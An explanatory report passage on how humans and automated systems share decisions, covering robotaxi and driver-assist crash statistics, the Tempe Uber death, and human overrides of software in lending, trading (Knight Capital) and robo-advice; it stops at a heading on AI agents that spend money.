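1. Waymo collects police crash records and mileage figures for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways.
2. It raises the human rate for injury crashes, because the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that people don't report 32 per cent of them to the police.
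3. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones.
4. It multiplies the resulting rate by the miles its own cars have driven.

Without the second step, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's reduction would still be about 74 per cent, compared with 82 per cent. Waymo does not apply this correction to crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

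The benchmark also counts each vehicle in a crash separately. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. Waymo knows only how often its own cars crash, so the rate per vehicle is the fair comparison.

Waymo counts every crash regardless of who caused it, partly because fault is a legal question. Counting only the crashes that were the robotaxi's fault could also be misleading. If a robotaxi often braked for no reason, other drivers might hit it from behind, but the count would usually leave those crashes out because the other drivers would get the blame.

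Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines fault using Waymo's reports of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 more, somebody ran into it from another direction. Four of the remaining six had mixed or unclear fault. However, Waymo wrote the reports, and the other drivers might have described the crashes differently.

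### How well the comparison holds up

The most common objection is that Waymo produces most of the evidence about its own safety. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* describes a separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. It covered about 50 million driverless miles and also found fewer crashes. Robotaxi companies must report even tiny bumps that ordinary drivers don't, so the researchers read 736 reports about automated vehicles and judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22 per cent of the crashes.

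On that basis, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower. The first result depends partly on the researchers' judgement, but if they had counted twice as many Waymo crashes, its rate would still have been 37 per cent lower than the human rate.

The results also differed between cities. Waymo's cars crashed 76 per cent less often than human drivers in Phoenix, 35 per cent less often in San Francisco, and 4 per cent more often in Austin, where they had driven few miles. According to Waymo's own figures, its largest reduction in injury crashes is in San Francisco, at 90 per cent. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they cover different crashes and years, but the average reduction may not apply to every city.

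Quartz reports another objection, that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. This limits what anyone can conclude about snow, country roads or motorways, but it doesn't undermine the comparison, because the human figures come from the same areas. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for the time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night.

Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, adds that the average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A sober, attentive passenger may want to know whether the robotaxi drives better than she does. Nobody records how many miles attentive people drive, so researchers can't calculate their crash rate directly. But even if attentive drivers had serious crashes at half the average rate, they would have had 29 over the same distance, compared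 with Waymo's three.

Insurance claims are another check, because they depend partly on who was liable. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied 25 million miles of robotaxi driving and found 90 per cent fewer injury claims than for people driving recent models. Comparing robotaxis with recent models removes some of the advantage of a newer car, but Waymo took part in this study too.

### Why deaths are hard to compare

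Suppose Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a fatal crash. When an event hasn't happened in *n* miles, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence, which here is about 1.1 per 100 million miles. NHTSA estimates that US roads had about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024 and 1.06 in the first half of 2025, so even a record with no fatal crashes would barely distinguish Waymo from an average driver.

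The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars, and Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. In San Francisco in January 2025, a collision between several vehicles, including an empty Waymo, killed one person. Later that year in Arizona, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo and died after landing in the road. In Dallas in August 2026, a pedestrian died after a car hit him and, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), knocked him into a Waymo.

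The Dallas crash happened outside the five areas and after June. The other two crashes give a rate of about 0.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, but with so few events the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 2.7. The national figure also isn't a proper benchmark, because it counts people killed on all kinds of roads, while Waymo's figure counts Waymo vehicles involved in fatal crashes, mostly on city streets.

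Waymo counts deaths with serious injuries instead of reporting them separately, because it considers the numbers too small. The fatal crashes in San Francisco and Arizona should therefore be two of its three serious crashes. Normally, far fewer than two in three serious crashes are fatal, so a 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes doesn't establish an equal reduction in deaths. More driving will settle this, since the number of serious crashes expected under the benchmark rises by about one every five million miles.

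### Mistakes that an average can hide

A fleet can have a good crash record and still repeat a dangerous mistake. Waymo's cars have illegally passed stopped school buses, whose flashing lights mean children may be crossing. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), Austin's school district recorded 19 violations, one while a student was crossing. Waymo said it had updated the software in every affected car by mid-November 2025. Most of the incidents happened after that, and in November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked.

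Those violations add to Waymo's injury figures only if a car hits somebody. A software fault can also affect the whole fleet. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis because some had driven past closed ramps into construction sites, as Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*.

A crash in January 2026 shows how hard it can be to judge what a good driver would have done. A child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo braked from 17 to under 6 mph before hitting her. She had minor injuries. Waymo calculated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to HotNews.ro's *Waymo, divizia de mașini autonome a Google, anchetată în urma unui accident*.

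That calculation covers the car's braking but not its choice of speed. Fox News' *Waymo under federal investigation after child struck* reports that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked cars were nearby. A careful person might have slowed down before the child appeared, and NHTSA is examining whether the car should have done so.

### What the public thinks

*Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (Puma) reports a January 2025 survey of American drivers by the motoring organisation AAA. In it, 13 per cent said they would trust a self-driving car to carry them, up from 9 per cent a year earlier, while about six in ten were afraid. The survey also found that 53 per cent would choose not to ride in a robotaxi. With 888 qualifying respondents and a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points, the rise in trust could be due to chance.

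Sixty-four per cent of the same drivers wanted automatic emergency braking in their next car, a feature that leaves them in charge until a crash is close. Robotaxis have spread to more cities since the survey, and opinion may have changed.

Riding in a robotaxi might make doubtful people trust it more, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal. A spokesman for AAA Idaho says his trip soon felt like any other ride, though he had also learned how the car's sensors worked. People who have used robotaxis may trust them more just because nervous people avoid them. A better test would be to offer free rides to a random half of a group of willing but doubtful people, then survey both halves a month later.

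### Why watching is harder than driving

The driver of a Level 2 car has to catch its mistakes after long stretches that gave her little reason to pay attention. If the car makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year has to catch about one a year, after hundreds of hours in which nothing went wrong. Bainbridge warned that people can't keep watching effectively under these conditions.

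Better software can make the car and driver together less safe if the driver becomes less attentive. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a car makes 100 dangerous mistakes per million miles and its drivers catch 95 per cent of them, which leaves five. An update reduces the mistakes to 40, but drivers relax and catch only 80 per cent, which leaves eight. A maker that counts only the car's mistakes would miss this increase.

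*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took an average of about 2.7 seconds to resume control after a warning. At 65 mph, a car travels nearly 80 metres in that time. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or other device, and less time if the situation was urgent.

The average takeover time is a poor basis for a takeover deadline, because some drivers are much slower. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers in a simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when asked to, with no emergency. Drivers who have taken the wheel may also not drive well at first. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

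Lack of time also affects what people decide. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, put drivers in simulated situations where an automated system suggested, for example, whether to swerve. With more than 3.5 seconds, drivers considered the system's accuracy and made choices that were close to the best by their own values. With less time, they tended to make a simple defensive choice whatever the system suggested. This may be sensible when they risk a collision ahead, but a defensive swerve can also cause a crash.

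All of these drivers received a warning or a suggestion. A Level 2 car may do something wrong without giving either, so the driver has to notice the mistake herself.

### The death in Tempe

In March 2018, a test car that Uber was developing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A paid operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds:

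| Before the impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The car detected Herzberg but did not recognise her as a pedestrian |
| Next 4 seconds | The software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path |
| 1.2 seconds | It recognised that a collision was imminent, then held back for a second in case this was a false alarm |
| 0.2 seconds | It warned the operator |

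The operator had been looking down at a phone streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash if she had been watching the road. But Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, to avoid conflicts with its own system. It had also reduced the operators in each car from two to one, and had done little to check whether the remaining operator was paying attention.

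The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, because she had a fair chance to prevent the death. But Uber relied on her alone to catch its software's mistakes, and inattention during a long, uneventful shift was one of the most predictable ways she could fail.

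### Tesla and other partly automated cars

Tesla owners do a similar job without training or pay. In 2019, a driver in Florida was using Autopilot, an older Tesla system, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla. It ordered the company to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

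The verdict shows that telling drivers to watch the road doesn't always protect a manufacturer, but one case can't establish how often Autopilot causes crashes. NHTSA examined hundreds of crashes before it closed an investigation of Autopilot in 2024. In more than half of those with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before the crash. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the cars' reminders to drivers to pay attention, and NHTSA then opened another inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

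NHTSA is also investigating FSD. Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that the agency was looking into 62 complaints of cars breaking traffic laws, for example by running red lights. Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene, while many drivers say their cars gave no warning before behaving erratically. Both accounts can be true, because a driver who is ready to intervene may still have too little time.

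We don't know how safe FSD is overall compared with ordinary driving. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes deaths in cars with one of the systems reportedly switched on, but parts of the federal records are redacted, and a system can be on without causing the crash. Tesla's published figures show more miles between crashes with its software on, but drivers choose when to use it and may switch it off where crashes are most likely.

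Insurers can avoid some of these problems by comparing cars' overall crash records instead of only the miles driven with the software on. In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation reported no convincing evidence that partial automation in Nissan and BMW models prevented crashes beyond those already prevented by features such as automatic emergency braking. Those features act when the driver has made a mistake, whereas a system that steers continuously gives the driver a reason to stop watching the road.

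### Four ways to deal with a car's limits

Designers have tried to make the driver more attentive, and also to make her unnecessary:

| Design | What it can prevent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Long periods of inattention | The driver looks at the road but thinks about something else |
| A safe stop without a driver | A crash when nobody responds | The car stops where other vehicles may hit it |
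| Remote assistance | A car getting stuck in an unusual situation | The remote worker gives a wrong or late answer |
| No steering wheel or pedals | A passenger taking over badly | Nobody in the car can move it |

A car that needs a driver should at least monitor whether the driver is paying attention, but many systems do this poorly. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated the safeguards of 14 partly automated systems in 2024, it gave 11 of them its lowest grade. It also studied 14 people who together drove a Tesla more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 warnings to pay attention. They usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel. Over time they learned when to expect the warnings and how to stop them, so a quick response did not show that they were watching the road.

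A car that can stop itself no longer depends on the driver's reaction, but Understanding AI found that most of Waymo's own mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. One car entered a San Francisco freeway by mistake and stopped in a lane just past the entrance ramp. A driver who tried to go around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. In Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, and the car stopped on his foot and stayed there for over eight minutes.

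Moving after a crash can be worse than staying still. In 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, owned by General Motors, stopped after hitting a woman whom another car had thrown into its path. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. A rule that a car should stay still after a crash would have helped her but not the teenager, so the car has to detect when someone is underneath it or refer the decision to a person who can.

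In remote assistance, a worker answers questions the car sends about its surroundings but doesn't steer it. This takes less skill than an emergency takeover and can often wait a few seconds, but the answer can still be wrong. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes a Waymo that correctly stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a question to a worker in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

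In the team-accuracy formula, this is a case where the person turned a right answer into a wrong one. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so people at the scene did no better. Waymo could reduce such mistakes by having the car stay put when its cameras and the worker disagree about a school bus, since waiting does little harm. It also needs enough workers to handle surges in requests. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, so many cars sent requests for confirmation at once that some waited in the road for an answer.

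Removing the steering wheel makes it clear to everyone that passengers aren't expected to take over, because they can't. It also avoids the extra blame that owners received in Arnestad and colleagues' experiments when their cars had a manual mode. In September 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA began examining how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). A month later, the agency began considering a petition, supported by three videos, which alleges that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones.

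Removing the steering wheel doesn't make the software safer. A company should remove the wheel only after its cars have driven safely for a long time without anyone using it, and the company needs staff nearby who can move a stuck car.

### Deploying early or waiting

Delaying robotaxis would also lead to more deaths if they prevent crashes. In *The Enemy of Good*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Groves (2017) modelled US road deaths under policies that allowed automated cars once they were 10, 75 or 90 per cent safer than the average driver. The 10 per cent policy saved more lives in nearly all scenarios, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades. Cars that are only slightly safer still prevent some deaths, and the model assumed that they would improve as they drove more.

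Whether early deployment saves lives overall depends on what happens after a bad crash. Suppose the human drivers whom robotaxis could replace are responsible for 100 deaths a year. Robotaxis that are 10 per cent safer would save 50 lives over the five years their makers take to develop cars that are 80 per cent safer. If a scandal then kept the better cars off the road, each year of delay would lead to 80 more deaths. Early deployment would save lives overall only if it caused an expected delay of less than about seven and a half months.

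California suspended Cruise's permits after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in 2023, partly because officials said the company had withheld video of it. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024. But Waymo kept expanding, so the backlash mostly hurt Cruise. The case therefore supports requiring honest reporting after a crash more strongly than it supports keeping every company off the road.

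Robotaxis might also increase traffic or attract people who would otherwise take a bus, which is safer than a car. Waymo argues that total mileage would have to rise by over 80 per cent to cancel its safety benefit, and considers such a rise unrealistic. If its injury-crash rate is 82 per cent lower than human drivers', its cars would have to drive more than five and a half miles for every human mile they replaced to cause more injury crashes. A net increase in crashes is therefore unlikely where robotaxis replace cars, but this calculation doesn't cover passengers who switch from buses.

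*Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (eWeek, 2025) reports that Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, analysed data from nearly 100 million Waymo miles and found 91 per cent fewer serious crashes. The article presents this record as a public health breakthrough. Keeping Waymo off surface streets like those it already serves would probably lead to more injuries. In a snowy city, Waymo could start with a small fleet and expand if the crash rate stays low.

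The argument doesn't extend to every company or to supervised cars. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. A regulator that wants the benefits of early deployment should make reporting this mileage a condition of each permit, so that it can tell how much safer a new robotaxi is than human drivers, if at all.

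## Finance: lending, trading and investment advice

A lender can take a day to reconsider an application, while a trading firm may have less than a millisecond to reconsider an order. A saver may not find out for decades whether her portfolio suited her. Mistakes in lending, trading and investment advice also harm different people.

| Decision | Time for a person to review it | Who bears the cost of an error | Whether anyone can undo it |
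|---|---|---|---|
| Granting a loan | Minutes to days | The lender and the borrower after a default; the applicant after a wrongful refusal | A refusal, if the applicant complains; a payout, hardly ever |
| Executing a trade | Often none | The trading firm, and other traders if prices jump | Seldom |
| Managing savings | Days to years | The saver | She can change the portfolio but not recover the lost years |

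### Car loans with and without a person

In 2013, one of the ten largest US car lenders introduced software that could approve loans and set their terms without a person. For each application, chance decided whether the software or a human underwriter handled it. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, analysed about two million of these applications, which led to some 140,000 loans:

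| | Human underwriters | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Profitability of the loans | 26.4% | 29.1% |
| Loans that defaulted, per 1,000 | About 235 | About 219 |
| Interest rate | | 0.44 points higher |

Many of the loans were still running at the time. Among those that had finished, the software's lead in profitability was almost the same, at 2.8 percentage points. Some of the extra profit came from borrowers paying more interest rather than from better judgement. But the software's borrowers also defaulted less often despite paying more, which suggests that it was better at choosing them.

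The underwriters' incentives explain part of the gap. Lenders bid against each other for these loans, so an underwriter who wants to win has a reason to underprice the loan. This lender had stricter rules for high-risk borrowers seeking more than 125 per cent of the car's value. Just below that limit, the underwriters' borrowers had lower credit scores and more bankruptcies, yet paid less interest than the software would have charged. Within three years, about 21 per cent of the underwriters' loans in this range defaulted, compared with 13 per cent of the software's.

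According to the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, people and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on risky and complex ones. Sending the hardest applications to a person, as a deferral rule normally would, would therefore have been a mistake in this experiment. The underwriters probably had little private information to make up for this, since the borrowers dealt with a car dealership. The experiment had no arm in which underwriters saw the software's answer, so it can't show whether the two together would have done better.

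### Letting lenders adjust the software's answer

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested human adjustment of software-recommended credit limits with 428 suppliers that let their customers pay later. The suppliers subscribed to a service whose software scored each customer and recommended a limit. For a randomly chosen half of the suppliers, the researchers added a slider to the screen, with an instruction to move the limit up or down to reflect the supplier's expertise and private information.

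Over the next two months, late payments fell 13 per cent more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it. The improvement came from private companies with no social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones with social media, perhaps because the software already had the useful information about them. The suppliers' notes suggest the kind of information it lacked, such as that one customer with weak finances had promised to pay because the supplier had offered generous terms from the start.

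The slider made payment worse for customers whom many suppliers were competing for. But suppliers with the slider received more orders overall, so they may have knowingly accepted more risk to gain sales, which the software wasn't designed to consider. Costello and colleagues had only two months of results and didn't register their subgroups in advance. Suppliers without the slider could often depart from the recommendation too, so the experiment compares more discretion with less and has no group in which the software decided alone.

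A Chinese lender to small businesses has tried three of the five decision arrangements. Its loan officers decided on applications alone until 2020, and software replaced them from 2021 to mid-2023. The lender then brought officers back because a legal cap on interest rates had led the software to refuse too many applicants. An officer now reads the software's recommendation, meets the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

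Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with what the software's recommendations would have earned. On average, the officers lowered profit by about 0.5 per cent of the amount lent, or 1,500 yuan on a loan of 300,000. They raised it in 52 per cent of cases, so the average conceals many good decisions and many bad ones:

| The officers did better when | They did worse when |
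|---|---|
| They noted facts about the borrower's suppliers or family support | They knew the borrower or the colleague who had brought the application |
| They recorded an explanation for a lawsuit | They had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or it was late on a Friday |
| An existing client had recommended the borrower | They didn't know the borrower's industry, or it was nearly dinner time |

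These are correlations, but most suggest simple remedies. The lender could keep officers away from applicants they know and stop counting approvals weekly. In July 2024 it began to judge officers explicitly on defaults as well as on the number of loans. Afterwards, private information helped officers more and most conflicts of interest did less damage, but complexity and tiredness did more damage.

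The officers may also be worth more than the average suggests. The software had recommended refusing 61 per cent of the loans the officers approved, and the lender had hired them to find customers it was turning away. The study also leaves out applicants the officers refused, some of whom might have defaulted.

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which loan officers improved on an already accurate algorithm by overriding it in a small number of cases. In *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026), Lu explains that the useful overrides came when the factors behind a recommendation seemed to contradict each other. Showing officers these factors hardly changed how often they disagreed with the algorithm, but their overrides improved more decisions. The officers wrongly refused fewer applicants without approving significantly more bad loans.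 Officers who disagreed too often made the results worse.

Explanations helped here, but they made wrong answers more persuasive in Xu and colleagues' melanoma experiment. This may be because a loan officer can check a list of factors against the file, whereas a fluent paragraph mainly gives her a reason to agree.

### When an override pays

Suppose, using invented figures, that a loan earns the lender $500 if the borrower repays it and loses $5,000 if she defaults. If *p* is the chance of default, lending makes money when

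**500 × (1 − *p*) > 5,000 × *p***

which means that *p* must be below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. An officer who approves 100 applicants the software refused earns the lender $17,000 if six of them default, but loses it $16,000 if twelve do.

| Override | It pays the lender if | Share of overrides that must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an applicant the software refused | Fewer than 9% of such borrowers default | More than 91% |
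| Refusing an applicant the software approved | More than 9% of such borrowers would default | More than 9% |

The usual test, that more than half of the overrides should be right, therefore doesn't work for loans. An officer can save the lender money even if 85 per cent of the applicants she refuses would have repaid. If a loan is also worth $1,000 to a borrower who repays it, and default costs a borrower $4,000, the break-even default rate rises to about 14 per cent. A regulator who counts gains and losses to both lender and borrower would want officers to approve some applicants on whom the lender expects to lose money.

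The 9 per cent depends on the type of loan. More than a fifth of the car lender's borrowers defaulted, but it still made a profit because it charged enough interest and could sell the defaulters' cars. Small samples are a problem here too. If six of an officer's 100 borrowers default, her long-run default rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 13 per cent.

### The loans nobody can check

A lender never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants misrepresent a lending algorithm's accuracy and fairness for everyone who applies.

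The gap can be larger for some groups than others. In loan data from the Australian bank CommBank, people from disadvantaged areas made 21.7 per cent of applications but received 19.7 per cent of the loans, according to *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021). The bank therefore has less evidence about the people a faulty model might harm most.

Selective labels also distort the record of human overrides. When a loan officer approves an applicant the software refused, the lender eventually learns whether the applicant repays, but when she refuses one the software approved, it never learns whether that applicant would have repaid. Only her mistaken approvals show up, as defaults, so an officer who wants a clean record has an incentive to refuse applicants.

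A lender that assigns applications to its officers at random can estimate how often some refused applicants would have defaulted by comparing strict officers with lenient ones. For example, a strict officer might approve 800 of 1,000 applicants and see 40 default, while a lenient officer approves 900 of 1,000 similar applicants and sees 63 default. If the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would, her 100 extra borrowers account for the 23 extra defaults. Their default rate of 23 per cent is above the break-even rate of 9 per cent, so the strict officer was right to refuse such applicants.

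That comparison provides no information about applicants whom every officer refuses. To learn about them, the lender has to approve some at random. If 15 per cent default, each test loan loses an average of $325, so 400 loans lose $130,000. This would narrow the estimated default rate to between about 12 and 19 per cent, which is enough to show that refusing these applicants saves money. Smaller loans would cost the lender less and do less harm to borrowers who can't repay.

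### Fairness and reasons for refusal

Lenders sometimes add human review to protect applicants from a biased model. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) examines a version in which the software flags its uncertain predictions for a loan officer. The officer may approve someone the software would have refused, which helps if the software was uncertain because its training data included few similar applicants. But the officer may also refuse someone the software would have approved. If the officer does this more often to members of a protected group, the review harms the people it was meant to protect.

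The lender should therefore count overrides in both directions for each group. Suppose officers overturn 10 of 100 uncertain approvals in one group and 25 of 100 in another. The second group might be riskier, but the lender can't check because it doesn't learn whether refused applicants would have repaid. It can instead give officers versions of the same file with only the applicant's name or neighbourhood changed. If they refuse one version more often, risk can't be the explanation.

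Lenders may also have to explain a refusal. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations entitle refused applicants to the specific main reasons, and saying that their score was too low isn't specific enough. In the EU, a 2023 directive on consumer credit gives people the right to a clear explanation and a human review when a lender assesses them automatically. The directive adds to the protection from the SCHUFA judgment, under which a score can itself count as an automated decision.

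A good reason for refusing a loan lets the applicant correct a mistake or improve her chances. "Your debts are too high for your income" does that if lower debts would have changed the decision, which the lender can test by running the application again with lower debts. The lender must also give a reason when an officer overrules the software, so an officer who refuses someone on instinct leaves the lender with no reason to state in the refusal letter.

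### Trades too fast to approve

People cannot review an automated trading system's orders one by one, but they can decide beforehand what the system may do, and they can stop it. Knight Capital, a US trading firm, failed at both on 1 August 2012. The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, investigated the failure. Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* summarises the technical causes.

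| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Knight moved the code that told its order router when it had filled a customer's order, and never retested the old function that relied on it |
| Shortly before 1 August 2012 | A technician copied new software to the router's servers but missed one, and nobody checked |
| Before the market opened | An internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified an error, and nobody acted on them |
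| When trading began | Orders for a new stock exchange programme activated the old function on the server without the new software |
| The next 45 minutes | The router kept sending orders it had already filled, and made over four million trades while handling 212 customer orders |

The router was making about 1,500 trades a second. A person who took two seconds to approve each trade could have examined only 1,350 in the 45 minutes. By the time Knight stopped the router, it had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold short another $3.15 billion. Knight lost over $460 million, and investors had to rescue the firm.

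Knight's staff did intervene, but they made the problem worse by removing the new software from the servers where it was working, which activated the old function on those servers too. They had no procedure to follow while they tried to diagnose a fault that was costing the firm millions of dollars a minute. A rule to disconnect first and investigate later would have required far less understanding of the fault.

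An automatic limit of $200 million on the unwanted positions would have stopped the router in under a minute and a half. This estimate makes the simplifying assumption that the positions grew evenly, by about $148 million a minute. Stopping the router doesn't return the money already spent, and somebody still has to decide how to sell the shares. That decision suits a person because it can be made over hours.

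Staff could have helped most by acting on the emails before trading began, when they still had time to find the fault, but the SEC notes that Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts. A firm that relies on people to respond to warnings should send each one to a named person with the authority to keep the system switched off.

### Rules for automated trading

The US already had a rule against this kind of failure. The SEC adopted its market access rule in 2010 to make brokers control the risks their trading creates for themselves and the market, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel. Brokers must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or whose price or size suggests a mistake. Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the rule. The penalty was much smaller than the trading loss, which had already given other firms a much stronger reason to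 check their controls.

The EU's rules, under a law called MiFID II, are more detailed. Firms must test their algorithms, set limits on the price, value and number of orders, and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. Alerts must reach staff within five seconds of a problem. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on.

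A regulator can more easily check that a limit exists than judge whether it is low enough. A firm that wants few interruptions to its trading may set a limit of $5 billion when it normally holds $50 million. An unannounced drill could also help here, with the firm feeding its system faulty orders in a test environment and recording how much the system would have spent before it stopped.

### Who gains from automated investment advice

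Savers have time to think, so the need for speed is no reason to exclude them from the decision. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019) studied software that builds a portfolio around an investor's existing shares and preferences. Investors who had held few different shares ended up with better returns, and the value of their savings fluctuated less. In a 2018 version of the study, these gains appeared among people who had held fewer than five. Investors who already held many had much less to gain.

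Simple arithmetic explains most of this. If *n* shares each have volatility *σ* and any two have correlation *ρ*, a portfolio with equal amounts of each has a volatility of

**σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)**

Suppose each share has a volatility *σ* of 40 per cent and the correlation *ρ* between any two shares is 0.3. An equally weighted portfolio's volatility is about 32 per cent with two shares, 24 per cent with ten and 23 per cent with twenty. The software can therefore help someone who holds two shares by adding more to the portfolio, without predicting which will rise.

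The lower volatility is more certain than the better returns, which may depend on the period studied. The investors chose whether to use the software, and those who did traded more and had more money than others, so a less active saver might get different results. D'Acunto and colleagues found that the software reduced but didn't eliminate common mistakes, such as selling winning shares too soon and holding on to losing ones.

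### Stock analysts and machines

*From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI analyst that predicted share prices from company reports, industry trends and economic data. It beat most human analysts, and did best where information was plentiful and clear. People did better on companies in financial distress and on those whose value lies in assets such as patents and brands.

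The researchers then gave the human forecasts to the AI as an additional input. *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (IR Impact, 2023) reports that the combination beat 57.8 per cent of the analysts' forecasts, beat the AI alone in most years, and made far fewer extreme errors.

People supplied information and the software gave the final answer, as in the experiment where physicians' lists of diagnoses improved AI models. An investment firm could do the same by asking its analysts to record their forecasts before they see the software's. It would still have to pay them to research companies, because an analyst who copies the software adds no new information.

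### Whether savers follow the advice

Good advice helps savers only if they follow it. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) report an experiment they ran at a large German savings bank. An AI assessed the risk of personal loans that customers could invest in. Twenty-seven bankers saw its assessments and then gave their final advice, which did not differ significantly in accuracy from the AI's.

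The researchers gave 130 customers advice on ten loans, and the customers had a chance of receiving the actual proceeds of one decision. On the four loans where the AI and the bankers gave identical advice, customers followed it 79.2 per cent of the time if they knew that a banker had been involved, and 68.3 per cent if it came from the AI alone. Customers followed the advice about as often when they heard only about the banker as when they heard about both the banker and the AI. Yang and colleagues conclude that the banker reassured customers, who didn't seem to expect better advice from a banker and an AI together.

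A banker can therefore be worth paying for even if she doesn't make the advice more accurate. But if her presence is equally persuasive when the advice is wrong, customers will follow about 11 more of every 100 recommendations, whether they are good or bad. A bank should check that its advice is good before it has a banker present it, and it shouldn't suggest that she has reviewed advice she has only passed on.

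People seem less reluctant to follow a machine's advice about money than about health. *Paging Dr. JARVIS!* (Larkin, Drummond Otten and Árvai, 2022), a University of Michigan study, compared how people responded to advice from AI and from a human expert in both fields. People preferred the human expert, but less strongly in finance than in health care. The study appeared before ChatGPT, so both preferences may have changed.

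People's preference for human advice may also depend on what the advice is. In a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Roberts tested investment advice on 384 people, who gave more weight to advice they thought came from a human, but only when it was to invest less than they had planned. If the result holds for real savings, customers would be most likely to discount an automated adviser when it advises them to invest less, and a bank might reserve its human advisers for those conversations.

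### AI agents with money to spend

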